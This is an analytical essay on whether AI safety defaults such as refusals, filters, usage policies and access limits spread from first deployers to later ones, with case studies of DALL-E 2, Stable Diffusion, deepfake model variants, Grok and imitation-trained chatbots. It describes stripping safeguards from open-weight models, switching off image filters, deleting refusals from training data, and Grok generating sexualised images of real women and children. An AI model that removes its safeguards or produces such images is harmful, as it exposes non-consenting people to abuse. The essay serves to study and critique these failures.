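# Whether the safety defaults of a first AI release carry over to later ones

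## The claim, the counterclaim and how to test them

A company that releases a new kind of AI system decides which requests the system will decline, what customers may use it for, how much the public learns about its tests and risks, and who gets to use it. A safety default is a protective choice of this kind that stays in force unless somebody changes it. The first deployer is the organisation that first makes a new capability available to outside users, and it has to set these defaults with little precedent. A follower is anyone who later releases a comparable capability, whether a rival laboratory with a billion-dollar budget or a hobbyist who downloads someone else's system, alters it and posts the copy.

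People who build and study AI disagree about whether followers keep the first deployer's safety defaults. Some think rivals copy a careful leader, so one company's caution becomes everyone's standard. Others think followers copy the capability but not the protections. Both sides are arguing about carry-over, which strictly means that a follower keeps a default because the first deployer had it, not for an independent reason.

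### Four kinds of default

Refusals and filters act on single requests. A refusal is a model's trained habit of declining, as when a chat assistant will not give a recipe for a nerve agent. A filter is separate software that inspects the request or the answer and can block it. When Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of its stronger models for material on chemical and biological weapons. Image generators have had filters too, including DALL-E 2 in 2022 and Stable Diffusion, but Stable Diffusion was downloadable, so users could delete its filter.

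A usage policy is a developer's set of written rules on what users may do with a model. Anthropic's rules barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The commentary *Two Anthropics* (2026) recounts the litigation that began when the department tried to renegotiate those rules.

Disclosure documents, such as the Risk Reports Anthropic has promised to publish every three to six months, describe a system's tests, limits and risks. An access limit restricts who may use the system. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to a small group of firms, so that they could secure vital systems before attackers had the same tool. The model is said to have found thousands of unknown software flaws.

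How firmly any of these holds depends on where the model runs. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and change the weights, or numerical parameters, of an open-weight model. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that someone could remove an open-weight model's protections by deleting the code that imposes a safety condition, or by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples) until some of its safety training is gone. The usage policy still exists, but the developer can no longer see who breaks it.

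GPT-2 is the precedent for treating release itself as a safety decision. OpenAI released the text generator in stages during 2019, starting with a small version in February and holding back the largest until November for fear of misuse. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled that not much had happened after the company released the weights, then immediately turned to the commercial merits of offering a programming interface.

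### The claim, premise by premise

The hopeful view is that a careful developer reaches a capability first, other companies see that its practices work and copy them, and the standard across the industry rises as a result.

The main modern statement of this view is Anthropic's "race to the top". In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, the company lists igniting such a race among its values, and speaks of setting the industry's bar for safety and driving others to do the same. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, gives the fullest version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible and "using market-like forces to induce them" elsewhere, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

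Amodei says rivals can adopt Anthropic's safety methods once it publishes them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such conversations those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes push companies to adopt such practices too. Amodei had given an example in late 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Anthropic had put an early team on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, although the work had no commercial use for years. Other companies then started interpretability teams, some because they were inspired and some, by his account, because they worried about their image, since "no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor."

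Every premise has to hold for the conclusion to follow, and they are not equally secure.

The claim assumes that the careful developer releases first, but care takes time, and a developer that delays can lose the position from which others would have copied its care. Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent from behind but works better from the front. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces in full his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, in which he repeated that the forces are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. At the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it did not want to start a race. ChatGPT came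 out in the meantime. OpenAI became the first to deploy a mass-market chat assistant, and later entrants had its defaults as their example.

The premise that rivals see the practices work combines two claims. The first is that rivals can see that the practices do not ruin the business. This is visible from outside: Anthropic has written that it put its stronger biological and chemical safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and its revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years. The second is that rivals can see that the practices prevent harm, which is much harder because an attack that never happened leaves no record. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem. It had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could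 no longer argue that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial gave it a strong case that the risk was high. Since rivals can mostly observe only cost and reputation, inexpensive and conspicuous defaults are likely to spread first, whether or not they protect the most.

*Two Anthropics* argues that a rival's incentive to imitate Anthropic weakens as Anthropic becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. In defending his record, Amodei listed measures that were "very costly to us commercially", including strong biological safeguards, to show Calvin that the company means what it says. The cost is good evidence of sincerity, but it also gives a less sincere rival a reason not to adopt the measures.

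The forum post *Don't rely on a race to the top* accepts that competition produces some safety improvements but denies that it solves the "adoption problem" of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. Anthropic has not claimed that imitation alone will do this. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported Amodei's hope that the company's scaling policy would press competitors into similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation, and his November 2026 essay proposes legislation. So the fair reading of the race to the top is that some developers first copy safety practices voluntarily, and law later requires them of the rest.

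### The counterclaim

The opposing view is that followers can learn from a first release without copying its protections. The release shows everyone that a capability exists, that people want it, and roughly what method produces it. A follower's model will write code or draw pictures just as well without the leader's filters, usage rules or reports, all of which cost money to maintain.

The early history of language models gives this some support. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, researchers at Google and Facebook (now Meta) pressed their managers for the resources to build large models. The managers mostly held off until late 2022, when ChatGPT's success apparently convinced them and both companies moved fast.

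Critics apply the same reasoning to Anthropic, which wants to lead by example. Shaya Zarkesh, who ran its internal research infrastructure team, published an open letter on 1 December 2026. According to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's belief that it must stay ahead, because only it will take the right precautions, has sped up the race the company meant to slow. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and calls the tension real, but he argues that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall.

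Open weights strengthen the counterclaim, because a follower can download the capability instead of building it. Bengio told Nolan that leading Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly six months, that China was making rapid progress in downloadable models, and that users of such models can remove the safeguards. By that estimate, a first deployer's access limit holds back a dangerous capability for about six months. After that, it matters more whether another developer releases its weights.

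*Two Anthropics* proposes testing the two views by comparing how quickly frontier capabilities spread with how quickly rivals adopt safety practices. Based on evidence up to May 2026, it concludes that capabilities spread faster. It gives no figure for either speed, so this conclusion is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the comparison is a sensible test.

The counterclaim has its own gaps. Google published the transformer, the design underlying all of these models, in 2017, and followers might have reached the same place a little later without a leader to watch. Followers also have their own reasons to add protections. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that customers get upset when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, and that companies then hurry to fix it. The sources don't establish a pattern, but companies plainly have more incentive to adopt defaults that spare paying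 customers trouble than defaults that protect strangers from those customers, because far fewer people push for the second kind.

### When similar behaviour is copying

Suppose two companies' assistants decline the same requests. Several ordinary causes could produce the match without either company looking at the other.

Laws, publicity and shared training methods can each make developers' safety practices similar without one developer copying another. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers of the most capable models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so any two large developers will eventually have one. In February 2023, Microsoft tightened its Bing chatbot within days of users posting its hostile replies, without needing a rival's example. Most developers train their assistants on people's ratings of sample answers, and raters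 with similar instructions will mark down similar answers, so the finished models will refuse similar requests.

Law is a complicated case because the first deployer's practice can shape the statute. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes voluntary safety frameworks as a foundation for regulation. A follower that then obeys the statute would comply whatever it thought of the first deployer, so the first deployer's influence is indirect and does not count as carry-over.

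Three tests help to separate copying from coincidence: timing, distinctive wording or structure, and stated attribution.

The timing test is whether the follower changed soon after the leader did, with no other likely cause in between. Its results can differ between followers, as they do for safety frameworks, which spread from Anthropic's first one in September 2023. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, which is decent evidence of influence. Meta took 17 months, according to *Don’t rely on a race to the top*. By then many companies had signed the Seoul commitments, a set of pledges from May 2024 that called for such a policy. The forum post *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* points this out but still judges Anthropic's policy a likely catalyst. A 17-month gap with a signed pledge in the middle is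 very little evidence of influence.

Similar wording or structure is evidence of copying only where the later company could easily have written something different. Two policies against biological weapons will both mention biological weapons, whether or not one was copied from the other. A shared odd phrase, arbitrary number or mistake is far better evidence. *Two Anthropics* observes that the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks share structural features with Anthropic's, but adds that the companies may have developed these features in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. Comparing the texts also can't show whether a company enforces a rule it has copied.

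Attribution is the most direct test, but its strength depends on who is speaking. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that after Anthropic's scaling policy "the other companies all followed suit", and added that Anthropic sometimes follows them. On the podcast he counted OpenAI's model spec, a public document on how its models should behave, as another result of the race to the top, because it has a lot in common with Anthropic's earlier method of training a model on written principles. In both cases Amodei is crediting his own company. A follower's statement that it took the idea from Anthropic would be much stronger evidence. Amodei hints at where to look for one when he says that people inside other companies responded to the scaling policy by pushing for something similar there. A follower's silence proves little, since few firms want to credit a competitor publicly.

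The counterclaim has to meet the same standard. Anyone who says that a first release caused later ones needs to show that other developers released their systems because of it and were not already planning to.

### Two measures of how well a default survives

Even when people agree on the causes, they can look at the same later releases and disagree about whether the default survived, often because they use different measures.

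Let *r*ᵢ be the refusal rate of follower *i*: the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that its system declines. Let *s*ᵢ be that follower's share of all use, with the shares adding up to 1. The use-weighted measure is

C = Σ *s*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ

and the weakest-follower measure is

W = min *r*ᵢ

where the minimum runs over every follower that has the capability in question. C is an average and W is a floor, so C can never be lower than W. Neither captures over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests, and a system that turned down everything would score 100% on both.

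Here is an invented example with four followers.

| Follower | Share of use | Refusal rate | Contribution to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 90% | 27.0% |
| 3 | 18% | 60% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

The contributions add up to C = 82.9%, while W = 5%. An improvement can raise one measure substantially while barely changing the other. If follower 3 improved to 90%, C would rise to 88.3% and W would stay at 5%. If follower 4 improved to 90% instead, C would rise only to 84.6%, but W would rise to 60%.

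The right measure depends on how the harm comes about. Some harms grow with ordinary use, such as when an assistant gives a careless answer about a drug dose or encourages a distressed person in a bad plan. Hardly anyone chooses an assistant because it will do this, so people's exposure depends on how the popular products behave, and C is the right measure.

Other harms need only a few determined people. Someone who wants help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid will try one system after another until one complies, so it doesn't help that 98% of use happens elsewhere. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that, without safeguards, models that could lead an unskilled person through such work might raise the number of people able to do it from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. W is the better measure for harms like these, and Bengio's warnings about open weights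 implicitly use it.

Plenty of misuse falls in between. Some people who would make a sexual image of a classmate with the app already on their phone would look for another tool if it refused, but many would not. If a fraction *d* of would-be misusers seek out the weakest follower and the rest use what everyone else uses, the average refusal rate they meet is (1 − *d*) × C + *d* × W. In the invented example, this is about 44% when *d* is one half. Much of the dispute over filters and uncensored models is about the size of *d*, which is an empirical question.

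The race to the top affects C far more than W. Most use goes through companies that have staff to hire, contracts to win and a name to protect, so recruits, customers and reporters can put pressure on them. An anonymous person who uploads an altered model has none of these concerns. W also depends on time, because a follower affects it only after gaining the capability. Until a follower without protections does so, the first deployer's restraint can keep W high, and defenders can use that time to fix the weaknesses the capability would let others attack.

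## Filters in image generators, from DALL-E 2 to open models

A text-to-image generator turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. OpenAI showed its first such system, DALL-E, in January 2021 and introduced DALL-E 2, which made much more realistic pictures, in April 2022. DALL-E 2 had unusually thorough protections. Within five months, anyone could download a comparable model that lacked most of them. Because the two models came out so close together, it is fairly easy to see which protections the later one kept.

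### Where a protection can sit

A developer trains an image generator on a huge collection of captioned pictures. Later a user signs in and types a prompt, the model makes an image, and the service displays it. OpenAI put protections on DALL-E 2 at each of these stages.

OpenAI first removed graphic and explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data. It explained that an unfiltered model would learn to make such images on request, and might make them even in response to innocent prompts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer*, people labelled a few hundred images by hand, and OpenAI used these to train a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. An algorithm then picked out more images that might improve the classifier, and people checked them. OpenAI ran the improved classifier on the hundreds of millions of images it had collected. It preferred removing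 too much to removing too little, since it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. This removed about 5% of the data, including many harmless images.

OpenAI tested its data filter by training two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy made far less explicit material, but it also drew almost only men when prompted for a CEO. The filter had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the data by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, perhaps because more of the pictures of women were sexualised. OpenAI brought both changes down to about 1% by giving the under-represented pictures more weight in training.

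The other protections applied while people used the product. Filters rejected prompts and uploaded photographs that broke the rules, and others screened the finished images. People had to sign up for DALL-E 2, explain why they wanted access and wait. OpenAI suspended users who entered too many suspicious prompts.

| Where the protection sits | DALL-E 2 in 2022 | After someone downloads a model's weights |
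| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | OpenAI removed explicit pictures before training | Remains in the weights, but further training can put the missing content back |
| Check on the prompt | Filters rejected forbidden wording and uploads | Absent unless the user installs one |
| Check on the finished image | Filters screened pictures before display | Works only while the user leaves it on |
| Account controls | Sign-up, waiting list, suspensions | Absent, because there is no account |

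Only the data filtering changes the weights themselves. The other protections are separate software and procedures that the developer runs around the model.

### From DALL-E 2 to Stable Diffusion

OpenAI first gave DALL-E 2 to a small group of trusted users. Its *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, dated 18 May 2022, reported that the model had generated more than 3 million images and that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. The beta followed in July, and OpenAI had dropped the waiting list by late September. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the page that introduced the product, said that the company's rules barred violent, adult and political images and that it had also taken steps to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people, including public figures.

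In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2 to be safe. Then StabilityAI made an open-source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew credited OpenAI for this. They knew of nobody who had clearly made particularly offensive pictures with DALL-E 2. Their evidence was thin, mostly Reddit posts by people who had tried to make pornography with it and had often lost their accounts.

Midjourney, another closed image service, opened to the public the same summer and had content rules that some users called censorship. A company that generates images on its own servers and under its own name has plenty of reasons to ban pornography, so these rules are weak evidence that Midjourney copied them from OpenAI.

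Stability AI, a start-up that had attracted little notice before that July, developed an open model that followed DALL-E 2. On 10 August it announced a controlled release of the model, Stable Diffusion, to researchers, who had to sign up with an email address and justify their request. Somebody leaked the weights online within days. On 22 August, Stability AI released them to everyone, 131 days after OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2.

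In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from the public code that the developers added Stable Diffusion's image filter only three days before the public release. The filter compared each finished picture with a list of 17 sexual concepts and blacked out close matches. It did not block violence or gore, and nothing limited realistic pictures of real people. Anyone running the model on their own computer could also switch the filter off.

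Stability AI therefore had a weaker form of OpenAI's protection against sexual images and, for 12 days, something like its access limit. The two sign-up procedures were very similar, but Stability AI may not have copied OpenAI's, since research groups often ask for an email address and a reason before they share a model. Stability AI had no protection for real people. That default had failed on the weakest-follower measure by the end of August 2022, because at least one capable model would depict anybody.

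### Who answers for a copy

Casper and colleagues concluded that OpenAI shared responsibility for what people did with Stable Diffusion. They argued that OpenAI's protections covered only its own product, while its announcement helped others build similar systems. Funding for such a system is easier to raise once people know it is possible, and OpenAI's paper also disclosed many details of the method. Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 had been a principal inspiration, but neither the company nor Stable Diffusion's users had to accept OpenAI's terms of use.

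Casper and colleagues call a developer in OpenAI's position an originator and regard originators as the bottleneck. Inventing a system is much harder than copying it, so originators are few, and they have a great deal of money and talent. Their decisions about publication and access also shape how the technology spreads. A regulator could watch a handful of such companies far more easily than it could track every copy. Casper and colleagues wanted originators to narrow what a system can do, restrict access to it, including its training details, and publish a full analysis of costs and benefits before release.

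They also accused OpenAI of writing a long risk report that barely mentioned copies. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI's own risk document, as quoted in the AI Incident Database, warned that the demonstration "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". However, none of OpenAI's protections addressed this problem.

Readers objected to a longer version of the argument, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. One wrote that if OpenAI decided not to build such a system, someone else would. Others pointed out that people also use cameras for sex crimes, and that societies punish the crimes without restricting cameras. Casper and colleagues conceded that generators of offensive pictures were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". They said a delay makes it less likely that regulation and safety research will fall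 hopelessly behind.

The dates support the objectors, since Stable Diffusion's underlying method, latent diffusion, came from academic researchers who posted it in December 2021, about four months before the DALL-E 2 paper. But OpenAI had shown the first DALL-E well before then, so its example may have influenced the academics too. DALL-E 2 most plausibly added money and public attention in the summer of 2022, when Stability AI needed both. The case against OpenAI depends on how many months that saved, which is hard to estimate. If an open model would have arrived in early 2023 anyway, OpenAI shares the blame for only a few months of harm.

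Organisations that release the weights of strong models may also be a better point of control than originators. Releasing those weights enabled misuse more than any other step, and few organisations can afford to train such a model and then give it away. Stability AI did so in 2022, and Black Forest Labs followed with its Flux model in August 2024. If both had kept their weights private, the people who altered those models would have had much less to work with, whatever OpenAI had published.

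### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022, Stability AI moved its protection into the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0 by removing sexual images. This was the only place where the protection could be distributed with the weights. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the aim was to protect against child abuse. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he wrote that an open model could not safely contain both children and sexual content, so one had to be removed.

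Stability AI had now adopted the measure that OpenAI used for DALL-E 2 seven months earlier. This is still a poor example of carry-over, because Mostaque's reason was specific to open models and he could have reached it without OpenAI. The idea might occur to anyone who has watched users switch off an image filter. Rando and colleagues had also recommended careful selection of training data that autumn, as probably much more effective than any filter on finished pictures.

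Many angry users accused Stability AI of censorship, as others had accused OpenAI and Midjourney, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money on Kickstarter for models without restrictions. One of its moderators argued that nobody restricts what an artist can draw with a brush. Mostaque answered that users could train the sexual content back in, and compared the model to a pizza base to which people add their own toppings. This was a good reply to the charge of censorship, but in making it he conceded that the protection would not stop anyone willing to do a little extra training.

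Some of the anger was about a restriction that did not exist. Prompts asking for the style of Greg Rutkowski, a popular game artist, had stopped working properly, and users suspected that Stability AI had removed artists from the data. Mostaque said it had not. The company had replaced CLIP, OpenAI's program for matching text with images, with an open version whose training data included fewer artists and celebrities, which apparently made the new model worse at imitating or depicting them. An outsider comparing the two versions of the model could easily have mistaken this for a safety default.

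The same difficulty affects later measurements. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 1,184 prompts chosen to elicit unsafe pictures, with all add-on filters off. Two were versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the other five were multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one system. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and recorded the share a classifier judged unsafe. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, the Stable Diffusion models averaged 28% and 20%, while the others ranged from 30% to 61%.

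Much of Stable Diffusion's apparent safety came from poor comprehension of prompts, which will disappear as open models improve. Leng and colleagues noticed that it often returned garbled pictures, which the classifier counted as safe. They took 50 complex prompts and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, one of the two versions, garbled 80% of its pictures for the unsafe prompts and 75.5% for the harmless ones. None of the five newer models exceeded 5.5% on either set. When the prompts were in Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models scored zero for unsafe content because they could not follow the instructions. Training-data filters may also have contributed, since Stability AI's *Stable Safety* says that the company filters unsafe images out of the data for models it develops alone.

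### Counting the deepfake variants

A deepfake is a synthetic picture of an identifiable person that looks authentic. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured how many altered copies of open models people had shared for making deepfakes by the end of 2024.

Most of these variants rely on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which lets a user alter a model with little computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. Suppose one layer of a model has a 3,000 × 3,000 grid of weights, or 9 million numbers. A LoRA of rank 16 represents the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, one 3,000 × 16 and the other 16 × 3,000. Together they contain 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. According to Hawkins and colleagues, making a variant that generates images of a particular person could take as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes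 on a consumer-grade computer.

They first collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. The 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the first one appeared in November 2022. Of the 2,804 people who uploaded them, about half had shared a single model, and one had shared 975. Uploaders often misapplied the tag to private individuals, including someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

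Next they examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for AI models of all kinds, leaving out those that hardly anyone had downloaded. They labelled each variant by hand from its name and description. About 2,080 variants were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Deepfake variants made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants.

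Uploads of models that generate images of celebrities jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. Hawkins and colleagues attribute this to Flux's better pictures and to how few resources users needed to adapt it. The timing fits, though LoRA training was also getting easier for other reasons in those months.

These figures count tools, so they do not directly measure harm. Hawkins and colleagues made no images, for ethical reasons. One downloaded model can produce any number of pictures or none, and the study could not cover models that people trade privately. It is also unclear how many of the models were meant for sexual use. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy" and well under 1% had a more explicit tag, but both sites ban sexual images of people who have not consented, which gives uploaders a reason to choose vaguer tags.

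The download figures also show that a late correction achieves little. When Hawkins and colleagues wrote, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which predates the removal of sexual images, still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. It was one of the two most popular versions there, and version 2.0 was not in the top two. Users may have had other reasons to stay with 1.5, such as its many add-ons, but Stability AI could not take back the weights it had already released.

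### Labels of origin

Some developers also mark generated pictures so that others can recognise them. This doesn't prevent abusive images, but it can limit deception. C2PA is a standard for attaching signed information about a picture's origin to the file. Google's SynthID makes invisible changes to the pixels that a detector can find. Taking a screenshot removes the information attached to the file, but the pattern in the pixels can survive.

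Stability AI says it is adding C2PA information to pictures from its hosted services, where it also filters prompts and outputs. This does not cover pictures that people make with its downloaded models. Counting the companies that support C2PA would therefore overstate how many generated pictures are labelled, because a company can support the standard and also release weights that people use to make many unlabelled pictures.

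Such a tally would also be weak evidence of carry-over, because a developer that starts labelling may be adopting an industry standard or obeying a law. A coalition that included Adobe and Microsoft founded C2PA in 2021, before DALL-E 2 existed, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of image generators to make their output identifiable.

### Grok, a closed follower without the filter

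Among the closed services, OpenAI has mostly built on its own earlier protections. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* described how ChatGPT, which wrote the prompts for the new image model, would refuse to write some of them. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the latest protections have the same foundations as the previous version's, although the company loosened some of its image rules in 2025. Other closed developers were not obliged to follow OpenAI's example, and one of them did not.

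Grok is the chat assistant of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X at the time. Users on X could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. The requests multiplied on 31 December, after Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

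Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that detected women and another that detected sexual content, and checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

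The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of these, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

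The center's total is higher partly because it included men and children and classed any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Neither team could tell which subjects had agreed to the edit. Even the lower estimate far exceeds the output of earlier deepfake sites. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who tracked Grok's account for 24 hours, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour (Fortune, 2026), compared with an average of 79 for the five leading deepfake sites.

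That comparison gives some idea of *d*, the fraction of would-be misusers who will seek out the least protected tool. Free tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, and anyone could have downloaded one of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted, but output on this scale appeared only when a popular app let people do the same thing by typing a reply. Oh's figures leave out pictures made privately, and some users were joining a public joke and would not have looked for a tool otherwise. Still, *d* seems to be well below one for this kind of abuse, so the filters on mainstream products prevent a good deal of harm even though anyone can download an open model without filters.

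The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports a Reuters test of Grok and rival products. Nine reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating edits, often saying that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama received the same requests and declined them all.

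If every failure to produce the picture counts as a refusal, Grok refused 18% of requests in the first round and 33% in the second, compared with 100% for the other three. The improvement could be due to chance. Even these rates overstate how often Grok refused, since only seven of its replies described the request as inappropriate. In other cases it returned an error, gave no answer or drew somebody else. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the test covers the milder end of the abuse.

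Both rounds took place after X had announced restrictions. On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. This reduced the volume considerably, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made images for free. On 14 January, X said that nobody could use the account anymore to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then left most requests for bikinis unanswered but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule did not cover the app or the website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

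Because Grok runs on the company's own computers, X could impose a new rule on all its users at once, something Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion. X could have done so much earlier. By the time it did, OpenAI had been publicly describing its protections for real people for more than three years. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that xAI deliberately left out such safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. On 6 January, while the images were spreading, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history.

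The timing suggests that public anger and regulators changed the company's mind. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started inquiries, and Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two days before X tightened its rule. This does not meet the strict definition of carry-over, because xAI had not kept the default when the example of other companies was its only reason to do so.

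In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on Grok's platform despite the restrictions. In October, Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok and began deciding whether X had broken British law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

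## How refusals pass from one chat assistant to the next

Most of DALL-E 2's protections were separate software that later developers could leave out. A chat assistant's refusals come mainly from training, so they are part of the model and show up in its answers. A developer who trains a new model on those answers can copy the refusals without meaning to.

### How an assistant learns to refuse

A language model first trains on a huge amount of text and learns to continue any passage. At this point it has no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers usually teach that habit in two stages. First, people write sample requests with the answers they want, including refusals of the harmful ones, and the developer fine-tunes the model to answer the same way. Second, the model generates several answers to each new request, and people pick the better ones. The developer trains another program,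 the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the assistant until the reward model scores its answers well.

OpenAI described this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in early 2022, months before it launched ChatGPT. That December Anthropic published a variant in which an AI system does much of the rating, guided by a list of written principles.

The ratings determine which requests the assistant refuses. If raters mark down every answer that touches on weapons, the assistant will probably turn away a student who asks about the Manhattan Project. Good ratings are expensive and a competitor can't see them, but it can see the assistant's answers and learn a lot from them about what the raters wanted.

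### Training on another assistant's answers

In the spring of 2023, several groups made cheap assistants by fine-tuning open-weight models, usually Meta's LLaMA, on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna and Koala were two of the best known. Some of these assistants gave replies that wrongly identified them as ChatGPT or as made by OpenAI, which is good evidence of copying.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, measured what this kind of training passes on. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens (word fragments) of imitation data and compared them with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's style carried over almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT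 itself.

The imitators did not gain ChatGPT's factual knowledge. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the general conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, apparently because the answers sounded confident.

Models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its caution along with its style. Gudibande and colleagues gave these imitators opening passages that tend to draw abusive text out of a language model. The more ChatGPT data a model had trained on, the less toxic its output was, because it had learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does. This is carry-over in the strict sense, even if the people who built the imitators never thought about it. The test was mild, though, since avoiding abusive language is easier than declining a well-disguised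 request for help with a crime. The study did not report how often the imitators declined such requests.

One assistant can copy another's refusals by accident. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a user's request, citing OpenAI's policy. An xAI engineer explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that some had ended up in Grok's training data. xAI had advertised Grok as less restricted than its rivals, so the company had not chosen to adopt OpenAI's rules.

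A developer who dislikes the refusals can remove them from the data before training. ChatGPT's refusals in 2023 often contained stock phrases such as "as an AI language model", so a text search could find many of them. Volunteers published a copy of the shared ChatGPT conversations with these answers deleted. Eric Hartford, a software developer, did the same to the training data for WizardLM, an imitation model, and released the resulting "uncensored" version in May 2023. The default therefore carried over to these models only when nobody deleted the refusals from their training data.

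### Published methods and borrowed limits

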